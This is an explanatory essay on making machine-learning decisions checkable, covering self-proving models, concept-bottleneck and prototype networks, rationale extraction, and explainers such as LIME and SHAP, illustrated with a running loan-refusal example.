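Accuracy tests measure average performance, so someone using a network that is right 95 times in 100 still doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to prove each answer to a separate checking program, the *verifier*. People write the verifier by hand for one kind of task, and running it must take less computation than finding the answer from scratch. The verifier receives the input and the model's answer, can question the model, and then accepts or rejects the answer.

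The verifier has to meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that for every input there is some way to convince it of the correct answer. *Soundness* means that if the answer is wrong, no model can get the verifier to accept it with a probability above a small number *s*, even a model with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. A model is then *β-self-proving* if

Pr[the verifier accepts the model's answer *y* to *x*] ≥ *β*,

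where *x* comes from the range of inputs on which the model will work. Such a model must be correct with a probability of at least *β* − *s*. Soundness protects the user on every single input, whereas *β* describes only how often the model succeeds in proving its answers.

Suppose the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both. The model outputs 53, followed by the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier multiplies and adds:

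1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

It then confirms that 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. This proves that 53 is their greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, and so cannot be larger than 53.

The verifier rejects every wrong answer, so *s* is zero for this task. If the model outputs 51, the verifier finds that 212 divided by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. If the model outputs 1, then 1 divides both numbers, but no proof exists, because any sum of whole-number multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53 and can't be 1.

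The verifier can check the proof without any information about how the model found 53. The model might have used the textbook method of repeated division, recognised a pattern in the digits, or guessed. In the experiments by Amit and colleagues, the model had to output its answer before the proof. The proof is therefore strictly a justification of the answer, and it would be just as good if the model had found the answer by a method that nobody understands.

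They trained small language models on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. A model trained only to give answers was right 99.8 per cent of the time but proved nothing. A model trained on examples that included proofs proved 60.3 per cent of its answers, and further training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3 per cent. The best model, whose training examples also showed intermediate steps of the calculation, was correct on 98.6 per cent of pairs and proved its answer on 96.0 per cent. On 2.6 per cent of pairs it was right but could not prove it, so a user who discards every unproved answer loses some correct ones. The method's main limitation is that each task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model.

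### Machine-checked mathematics

Lean, a language for writing proofs as computer code, already gives mathematicians a verifier for a very wide range of problems. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. Amit and colleagues treat models that write such proofs as special cases of self-proving models.

One example is AlphaGeometry, a system that can formally prove olympiad-level geometry problems. Other models write proofs in systems such as Lean, Coq and Metamath. A mathematician who doubts a theorem can have a program check the model's proof, and doesn't need to know how the model found it.

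People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, since Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. They also have to check by hand whatever the code leaves out, because Lean can catch an error such as a wrong sign only in arguments written in code.

The same guarantee does not hold when people do the checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A loan officer who questions a chatbot about an application does not check its answers that precisely.

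### What the refused applicant can reply

If the bank's network predicts defaults better than its loan officers did, that is a reason to use it, but it doesn't tell an applicant who complains whether somebody entered the car loan twice. Even an accurate network will refuse the wrong person if the file is wrong, and a test of average accuracy won't show who that person is. Babic and colleagues oppose mandatory explanation and think the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare is overstated, but in a passage that the journalist Dave Pearson quotes, they allow that in some settings people may reasonably give up some accuracy as "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

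A test also covers only the conditions that somebody sampled. The Swedish trial took place at four sites in one part of the country, with one manufacturer's X-ray machines and one version of Transpara, so it can't guarantee the same results with different machines or after a software update. Cinà and colleagues add that clinical trials often fail to reflect ordinary practice and quickly go out of date. They also reject London's comparison with drugs, because hospitals let only specialists operate complex equipment such as radiography machines, so that the person in control understands how it can fail.

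In one study, networks that read chest X-rays did well on images held back from their original dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals, CLP Magazine reports. The second round of testing exposed this weakness without any explanation. The researchers then used explanation methods to identify the image features the networks relied on, and found that the networks had learned shortcuts. They warned that some shortcuts could work in both the original and the outside data, so external testing alone "may be insufficient" to detect them, according to HealthExec. London could answer that this calls for more varied tests, but researchers first need some idea of what to vary, which explanations can supply. Studying a network across many images is also the use of explanations that Ghassemi and colleagues accept.

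Cinà and colleagues conclude that developers don't have to choose between validation and explanation, since they can test a network thoroughly and also explain it. That holds whenever explanation doesn't reduce accuracy. When it does, London's question of how many patients the readable model would fail still needs an answer, and Cinà and colleagues accept that people must weigh this case by case.

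Proof avoids the problem with averages, but it is hardly ever available for decisions about people. A program can verify that a greatest common divisor is 53 because arithmetic determines the right answer, but it can't verify a 31 per cent risk of default in the same way, because nothing in a loan application determines whether the applicant will default next year. The bank could still prove some general facts about its network. If no weight on debt in the first layer and no weight in any later layer is negative, extra debt can never lower the predicted risk, whatever else the application contains. This rules out one absurd kind of decision for all 300,000 refused applicants, but none of them can learn from it whether their debts or their recent move led to the refusal.

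Lending is also harder to test than breast screening. The Swedish researchers could confirm cancers in the women whom the radiologists had recalled and look for later cancers in those they had cleared. The bank sees repayments only from people it lent to, so it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. It could test the network fairly by lending to a random sample of the people the network would refuse and counting the defaults, but applicants outside the sample would still have no way to find an error in their own case.

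## Networks whose predictions are computed from their explanations

Average accuracy doesn't show why a particular applicant was refused, and an explainer attached to the network might name the wrong cause. A self-explaining network should avoid both problems because it computes its decision from the reasons it shows. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that people who make serious decisions with machine learning should use models they can read instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones.

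### Right nine times in ten

Suppose the bank fits a simple rule to its network's decisions and prints the rule in its letters. If the rule gave the same answer as the network on every possible application, the bank could use the rule instead of the network. So as long as the bank still needs the network, the rule must differ from the network on some applications. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with its model 90 per cent of the time. Recipients can't tell whether their own case is in the other 10 per cent, so she concludes that they can't trust any of the explanations, or the model being explained.

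Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a rule based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately. Using that rule as the explanation would mislead black defendants into thinking their race was the reason for their score. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

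The argument is strong against explanations that are themselves models, but weaker against a counterfactual, which covers only one applicant and is incomplete rather than wrong. Rudin still thinks counterfactuals are not enough for serious decisions, because people often know things that are not in the database. If a loan officer hears that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, a counterfactual about debt doesn't show how much the new job should lower the 31 per cent risk. With a readable model, the officer could see how much income counts.

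A readable model for loan applications might be an ordinary scorecard. Photographs and free text have no columns labelled "income" or "debts", so researchers have had to design networks that first produce something readable and then calculate the prediction from it.

### A scorecard with changing weights

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from the scorecard's sum but let a neural network set the weights afresh for each input:

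*f*(*x*) = *θ*₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + *θ*₂(*x*)*h*₂(*x*) + … + *θ*ₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)

Each *h*(*x*) measures how strongly a concept is present in the input *x*, and each *θ*(*x*) is the weight of that concept for this input. The explanation is the list of concepts and weights. This design, known as SENN, is one kind of self-explaining network in the wider sense, because its prediction is the sum of the products *θ*(*x*)*h*(*x*).

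Computing the prediction as a weighted sum does not guarantee a useful explanation, however. If the weights could vary freely, the network could set one concept to 1 for everybody and do the entire calculation in that concept's weight. Weights that change quickly also mislead. Suppose an applicant's debts take up 0.5 of their income and the weight on debt is 2, so debt adds 1.0 to the risk score. The applicant would expect more debt to raise the score. But if the weight drops to 1.5 when the share rises to 0.6, debt adds only 0.9, and the extra borrowing lowers the score.

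Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a stability penalty to the training objective:

‖∇*f*(*x*) − *θ*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)‖

The first term is how the prediction responds to small changes in the input. In the second, *J* describes how the concepts respond to those changes, so the product is how the prediction would respond if the weights stayed fixed. When the two terms match, the network behaves like a scorecard for inputs close to this one. The number *λ* sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.11 per cent of digits correctly without the penalty and 98.7 per cent with the strongest penalty tested.

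People can supply the concepts, or the network can learn them. Learned concepts have to retain enough information to reconstruct the input, and only a few should be active at a time. They have no names, so the user has to work out their meaning from the training examples that activate them most. On the digits, one concept seemed to represent the diagonal stroke of a 7 and another a stylised 2. On small colour photographs, the concepts mostly represented dominant colours and stripes. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background caused the error.

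An engineer can use a clue like that, but the bank can't put a nameless concept in a refusal letter. Learned concepts may also differ from the ones specialists use. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to read radiologists' concepts, such as bone spurs, from a SENN trained on knee X-rays, but did so no more accurately than from an ordinary network.

### This head looks like that head

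Another approach is to explain by example. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, which identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of photographs from its training set. An ordinary image network first converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of between 128 and 512 numbers. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, as lists of the same length. For each prototype it calculates the squared distance *d*² to all 49 patches and turns each distance into a similarity score,

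log [ (*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*) ],

where *ε* is a small constant, so that a closer match scores higher. It keeps the best score for each prototype, multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With only these two prototypes, the total score would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447, or about 3.23, for clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954, or about −0.53, for Brewer's sparrow.

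Training first moves the patches of each photograph towards the prototypes of its species and away from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, and finally adjusts the weights. The replacement matters for faithfulness because the user then sees exactly what the network compared the new photograph with.

But the network compares lists of numbers, and two patches with similar numbers don't have to look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that specially crafted noise, or even JPEG compression artefacts, could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, reproduces an example in which a related design gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to parts that people may find quite dissimilar, and describes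 the problem as unresolved. Even when two parts do look alike, the user has to guess what made them similar to the network. A birdwatcher who sees two matching heads may think the network matched the stripe above the eye when it responded to the blurred background. The explanation is faithful in that the comparison did produce the prediction, but the birdwatcher has a false belief about what the comparison was based on.

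Chen and colleagues report that networks with prototypes are about as accurate as the same networks without them. A later version, *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), reached 86.4 per cent on the birds, close to the 86.5 per cent of a network that only shows which parts it attends to. These comparisons may slightly favour the prototype networks. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that ProtoPNet's published code let accuracy on the test photographs influence training, and that the code for several of its successors didn't set aside separate photographs for tuning either.

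### A selector and a predictor

For text, the readable part can simply be a few words of the input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the task between two networks. A selector reads the whole text and marks each word as in or out. The selected words are the *rationale*, and a predictor makes its prediction from those words alone. Nobody tells the selector which words matter. The two networks train together to minimise

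(prediction error)² + *λ*₁ × (number of words selected) + *λ*₂ × (number of switches between in and out)

The last term favours phrases over scattered words. A selector that picks the third, fourth and fifth words of a sentence switches twice, while one that picks the second, fifth and eighth switches six times, so its penalty is three times as large for the same number of words.

Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews whose writers had separately rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth). For ratings of appearance, the selector kept 14 per cent of the words, and 96.3 per cent of those came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance. The figure was 95.1 per cent for smell but only 80.2 per cent for palate. In a second test, on finding similar questions in a forum for Ubuntu users, the network did slightly better with about 12 per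 cent of the words than with the full body of the question (54.6 against 53.0 out of 100), perhaps because much of the discarded text was irrelevant.

A rationale shows which words the predictor used but not how it used them, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out. Yu and colleagues (2019) describe a worse weakness, which they call degeneration, in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. Because the selector reads the whole review, it can determine the verdict itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it might select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would soon learn this code and be right every time, and the rationale would be as short as possible, but a selected word such as "the" would explain nothing about the verdict.

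Something close to this happened with a review that complained a beer was cloudy, looked like swamp water, and had neither a head nor lacing (the foam that clings to the glass). A selector that received the likely verdict as an extra input chose a full stop, "looks", and the word "no" twice. A reader of that rationale would learn that the beer lacked something, but not that it lacked a head and lacing.

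Yu and colleagues repaired the design by adding a third network, which is trained to predict the verdict from the words that the selector left out. The selector is now trained to make the predictor accurate and the third network inaccurate. If it passes on only a first word that serves as a code for the verdict, all the real complaints stay in the remaining text, where the third network can use them. With this change, the rationale for the same review became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Yu and colleagues proved that a rationale which is sufficient, short and leaves little evidence behind minimises the new training objective, though training may not find that minimum. The method works less well when a reviewer repeats the verdict in every sentence, because no short rationale can then contain all the evidence.

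Merlin-Arthur training makes the opponent a selector instead, borrowing completeness and soundness from the interactive proofs in the previous section. The predictor, Arthur, receives a few words from a review and answers "positive", "negative" or "don't know". One selector, Merlin, picks words that lead Arthur to the right answer, and another, Morgana, picks words from the same reviews that lead Arthur to a wrong one. The first-word, last-word code fails because Morgana can pass on the last word of a negative review and Arthur will call it positive. To do well with both selectors, Arthur has to rely on words that seldom occur in reviews with the opposite verdict and answer "don't know" to the rest. If Arthur is usually right with Merlin's words and rarely wrong with Morgana's, the words themselves must carry information about the verdict. This depends on how thoroughly Morgana searches,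 since a code can survive training if Morgana never finds the words that exploit it.

### Correcting the double car loan

In a *concept bottleneck*, the readable quantities have names chosen in advance. Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match human-supplied labels. The later layers receive only these units' outputs, the concept scores.

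Suppose the bank's network first calculates *a* for steady income and *b* for debt burden, each between 0 and 1, and then computes

score = 2*a* − 3*b*

and lends if the score is above zero. For the refused applicant *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8, so the score is 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6. The loan officer checks the debts, finds that somebody entered the car loan twice, and corrects *b* to 0.1. The score becomes 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 and the bank lends. The officer didn't need to understand how the network arrived at 0.8. This would not work with the lung-nodule networks that Elton criticised, where changing an attribute leaves the diagnosis exactly as it was.

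Koh and colleagues tested the idea on more than 36,000 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, and on nearly 12,000 photographs of birds, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training:

- *Independent* training teaches the second half of the network on the true concept values that people supplied.
- *Sequential* training teaches the second half on the values that the finished first half produces.
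- *Joint* training teaches both halves at once and balances errors in the concepts against errors in the final prediction.

On the X-rays, which were graded from 0 to 3, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error was 0.418 for the sequential and joint networks and 0.441 for an ordinary one. The sequential network also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary one. On the birds, the ordinary network named the wrong species 17.5 per cent of the time, the joint network 19.9 per cent and the other two about 24 per cent.

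The researchers then simulated an expert by replacing concept scores with the true values. Correcting just two concepts on each X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Real experts make mistakes and take time, so this is an upper estimate of the benefit. In another experiment, each bird species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds and the joint network 48.2 per cent. The joint network probably did better because many species share a wing colour, so it couldn't learn to predict that colour from a single background.

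In one case, however, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse. This happened when joint training gave the concepts very little weight. The units were still named after the concepts, but the second half of the network had learned to use other information in them.

### What else a concept score can carry

A score can carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call *leakage*. For example, the first half of the bank's network could output a debt burden of 0.80 for a heavily indebted applicant who has lived at the same address for years, and 0.84 for one with the same debts who has just moved. The second half can then penalise the move, while the refusal letter mentions only debts. The letter correctly identifies the score that produced the refusal, but that score no longer measures only debt.

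*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on leakage in which replacing the concepts with random words gave about the same accuracy. This can happen once there are roughly half as many concepts as activations feeding the layer, because the final step can then rebuild the original activations from the concept scores, whatever the concepts are called. Using a small number of concepts doesn't always prevent leakage. De Santis and colleagues gave random words to an earlier method that labels each concept only on photographs of the species it belongs to, so a word that is present only in photographs of crows is equivalent to the answer "crow". The method nearly matched an unrestricted network while using only one or two of these words per prediction.

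Independent training reduces the problem because the second half cannot learn a code from the first half's decimals. The usual training requires only that a network can predict each concept from its unit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a more direct repair, which is to also require that the concept be enough to predict the unit's value. If two applicants have the same debts, the debt unit then has to give them nearly the same value, which leaves little room for information about their address. A third option is to let each prediction depend on very few concepts.

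### Concepts that a trained network already uses

Concepts that people choose in advance may also be unsuited to the task. De Santis and colleagues found entries such as "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show, in lists that language models had proposed for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. Their method instead takes its concepts from a network that already does the task well.

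They began with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1, a model that handles text and images, ten photographs that activated the feature strongly and ten that didn't, and asked it for a short name. Because such a name is only a guess about what the feature responds to, they trained a new concept layer instead of using the features as the bottleneck. To create the training labels, GPT-4.1 marked each named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 photographs. A final layer computes the prediction as a weighted sum of the concept scores. Naming and marking the 2,648 concepts for ImageNet cost a little over 400 dollars, or about 16 cents per concept.

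To limit leakage, they controlled the number of concepts needed to account for 95 per cent of a prediction. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 points, ignoring signs, the total is 10. The three largest cover 90 per cent of it and the four largest cover 96 per cent, so the count is four. They compared methods at an average count of five.

Such an explanation can help a user correct an error. One network misdiagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not there. Setting that concept to zero changed the diagnosis to the correct one. A dermatologist could make the same correction by looking at the lesion.

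With about five concepts, the method was more accurate than the same procedure with random words, but this advantage mostly disappeared with ten or more. Even with few concepts, random words did far better than chance. The concept layer also detects some concepts poorly. For the worst tenth of the skin concepts, a photograph with the concept scored higher than one without it only 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This was measured against GPT-4.1's labels rather than a doctor's. Although the last step is a readable sum, the calculation of each concept score is still a black box, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge.

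The result is also a new model rather than an explanation of the old one. A hospital that makes its diagnoses with the new network gets the reasons for those diagnoses. If it keeps the original network and uses the new one only to explain it, Rudin's objection fully applies, because the two will disagree on some patients. The same is true of the similar method in *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which extracts concepts from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and uses a language model to discard concepts such as those that describe only the background.

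### The price in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. When DARPA announced its explainable AI programme, it illustrated the trade-off with a chart that, she points out, was not based on data. She has good evidence for her view where data comes in meaningful columns. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

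Rudin's other example is close to the bank's case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model she had helped to build won a prize. If that holds for the bank's own data, the bank doesn't need a neural network, even a self-explaining one.

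Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect readable models to exist. Many different models often fit the same finite data almost equally well, and a larger set of such models is more likely to include a simple one. She presents this as a conjecture, and it does not cover how hard the simple model is to find. It is also less convincing for photographs, where the measured gaps in accuracy are small but persistent.

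| Source | Task | Correct without the constraint | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Handwritten digits, strongest stability penalty | 99.11% | 98.7% |
| Koh and colleagues | Bird species, joint training | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Koh and colleagues | Bird species, independent training | 82.5% | 76.0% |
| De Santis and colleagues | Bird species, about five concepts | 76.67% | 73.70% |
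| De Santis and colleagues | Skin lesions, about five concepts | 79.37% | 72.75% |
| De Santis and colleagues | ImageNet, about five concepts | 76.15% | 72.18% |

The studies started from different networks, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The accuracy gap is largest for skin lesions, where it may matter most. The readable network misclassifies about 66 more photographs per 1,000 than the unrestricted one, a third more errors. Allowing more concepts narrows the gap (accuracy averages 75.51 per cent over settings from five to thirty) but also increases leakage. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis says that black-box models still outperform his.

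London's question about the readable model's extra victims is about these losses. A doctor who corrects wrong concepts might recover more than the 66, as the simulated corrections on knee X-rays suggest, but nobody can tell without testing doctors and the network together. Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain serious decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. It would not protect the patients here, because the interpretable model is less accurate. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. This rule seems more useful, because it would give the people who have to choose figures like those in the table.

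### A language model with 33,000 concepts

Language models are harder to build this way, because no short list of concepts covers everything people write about. The most ambitious attempt so far comes from Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models. Its *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter language model and described it as the first that can trace any token (a word or part of a word) it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

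Guide Labs' technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains the design of Steerling-8B. Software labelled over a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. The model has a concept layer between the main body of the network and the last step, which scores every possible next token. Each score is a sum of contributions from the concepts, so users can see exactly how much each one added. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept and watch how the text changes.

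Guide Labs' main finding is that adding the concept layer made models slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale, while its measures of interpretability improved. The company trained models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power and on two types of language model. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison does not separate the effect of the concept layer from that of using less computing power, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. However, those experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so the company is extrapolating when it expects the overhead to be even smaller at that size.

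Guide Labs is also judging its own product by measures it chose. Its *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* states that the concept layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The technical paper describes a looser design, in which the layer also has features that the model learned on its own and a residual that carries whatever is left over. How much of a prediction passes through concepts rather than the residual therefore has to be measured. Guide Labs' announcement of Steerling-8B puts the concept layer's share of the contributions to each token at over 84 per cent on held-out text, and the technical paper reports that this share rises with scale.

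The concepts' contributions are added into the score, so they do affect the model's decisions. This answers the objection in a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, that training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect. Leakage is a more serious worry, because a unit labelled "debt" may also pass on other information, and the experiments on image networks show how easily that happens. A reasonable test, which outsiders could run, is to suppress a concept and check that only the expected part of the text changes.

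Even without leakage, the explanation would cover only the final step. If the bank had Steerling-8B write its loan decisions, the contributions would show which concepts favoured the word "refused" over "approved". The earlier layers would already have compared the debts with the income, and those layers are as hard to interpret as any other language model's.

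## Attached explainers that score inputs or imitate the model

The bank would have to replace its network to get a self-explaining one, which would make more mistakes on some tasks, such as diagnosing skin lesions. An attached explainer avoids both problems because it leaves the network and its predictions unchanged.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) argued that an explainer should treat every model as a black box. It would then work on kinds of model not yet invented, and people could use it to compare several models in the same terms. Explainers of this kind handle images, text and tables, as Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Hepburn point out (*bLIMEy*, 2019). A regulator or consumer group could run one without help from the bank's engineers, as long as the bank let them submit applications. But Rudin's objection that an imitation must sometimes differ from the model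 still applies, so the case for attached explainers depends on how faithful they are to the model.

### LIME and the word "Posting"

Ribeiro and colleagues' own explainer, LIME, imitates a model only in the neighbourhood of one input. To explain how a classifier sorted a message, it takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of copies of the message and removes a random selection of words from each.
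2. It runs the classifier on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few words to the classifier's outputs.

The explanation is the list of those words with their weights. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for an altered copy *z* and *g*(*z*) is the weighted sum's estimate of it. The weight *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²) shrinks as the copy's distance *D* from the original grows. The user chooses *σ*, which sets the size of the neighbourhood.

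Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of the test messages. For one message, LIME showed that it had relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy test could not reveal the classifier's reliance on such words, because the test messages came from the same collection.

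LIME can describe a model only in terms of the parts it removes. If a network labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, hiding patches of a photograph will not reveal this. A weighted sum also fits badly where the model's output bends sharply near the input, though LIME can measure the fit on the altered copies and report it to the user. In 2016 an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network. Explaining the bank's 300,000 refusals would take about ten days at three seconds each, or nearly six years at ten minutes each.

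### Sharing out a refusal

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the difference that these facts make to the output. If *v*(*S*) is the output when only the facts in the set *S* are known, the score of fact *i* out of *n* facts is

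*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

summed over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the average change in the output when *i* becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the facts could become known.

A simpler network might read only income and debt and output a probability of approval. The probability is 0.5 with neither known, 0.3 with only income known, 0.4 with only debt known and 0.1 with both known.

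| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 |
| Debt, then income | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The scores sum to −0.40, which matches the drop from 0.5 to 0.1. Income alone lowers the probability by 0.2 and debt alone lowers it by 0.1. The remaining 0.1 occurs only when the two are combined, and the rule splits it equally between them.

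Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley scores always add up like this and are also consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a fact makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other facts are, the fact's score does not go down. Exact scores take a lot of computing, since twenty facts form 1,048,576 sets, so in practice SHAP has to estimate them. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, as LIME does, but it weights the sets so that the fit estimates the Shapley scores.

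### Slopes

Anyone with access to the network's weights can use gradients, which are much quicker to compute. For each input, the gradient measures how fast the output would change if that input alone rose slightly.

A slope can miss an input that clearly mattered. Suppose a network's risk figure rises by half a point for each percentage point of income that goes to debt, up to 40 per cent, and is flat above that. For an applicant at 47 per cent the slope is zero, although debt has added 20 points. *Integrated gradients* correct this by averaging the slope along the straight path from a baseline input *b* to the actual input *x*:

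*φ*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

With a baseline of no debt, this gives the full 20 points.

For images, software usually displays the scores as a saliency map, a heat map over the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the slope back through the network. GradCAM measures slopes at a late layer instead of at the pixels, so its map highlights whole regions.

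### What goes in the blank

A network needs a number for every input, so an explainer can't leave the debt out. It has to substitute another value, and the 0.3 and 0.4 in the loan example depend on its choice. It could use a fixed reference, such as a debt of zero. The interventional version of SHAP draws debts at random from all applicants and averages the outputs. The conditional version draws them only from applicants who match the known facts.

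These choices can produce very different scores. Suppose a network reads only income and approves low earners with probability 0.2 and high earners with probability 0.8. Half of the applicants are low earners with large debts, and the other half are high earners without large debts. For a low earner, interventional SHAP scores income at −0.3 and debt at zero. Conditional SHAP scores each at −0.15, although the network never reads debt, because large debts imply a low income and so either fact alone lowers the expected probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.2.

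A bank that has to report the factors "actually considered" should therefore not use the conditional version for its letters. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version is right for a different purpose. The interventional version describes the model, while the conditional version describes how the inputs relate to the outcome in the data, which may matter more to a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response. The conditional version can also reveal that a model indirectly depends on a characteristic its makers left out. The interventional version's weakness is that it runs the model on combinations of facts that no real applicant has, where the output may be arbitrary.

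Chen and colleagues tested both versions on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They replaced up to ten facts about each applicant with average values, in order of their scores, and the predicted risk fell much further with interventional scores. But their model was a simple weighted sum, for which the interventional score is by definition the change this replacement causes. The test confirms that the scores suit this purpose, but it is weak evidence of how well they would work on a neural network.

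The dispute continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents the arguments on both sides and says the choice between versions is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based scoring.

### One pass per refusal

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, cut the cost by training a second network to output all the scores in one pass. The training needs no examples of correct scores. It hides a random set of facts, measures how far the remaining facts *S* move the output, and penalises the explainer by

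[ *v*(*S*) − *v*(none) − (sum of the scores of the facts in *S*) ]²

In the loan example, income alone changes the output by −0.2 and debt alone by −0.1, but the scores must sum to −0.4. The Shapley scores are −0.25 for income and −0.15 for debt, the pair with the smallest total penalty. Each differs by 0.05 from the change measured for that input alone.

On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP had to run the model between 1,200 and 2,000 times per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. At that rate, explaining the bank's 300,000 refusals a year would take at least 360 million model runs with Kernel SHAP, compared with 300,000 passes through FastSHAP's explainer.

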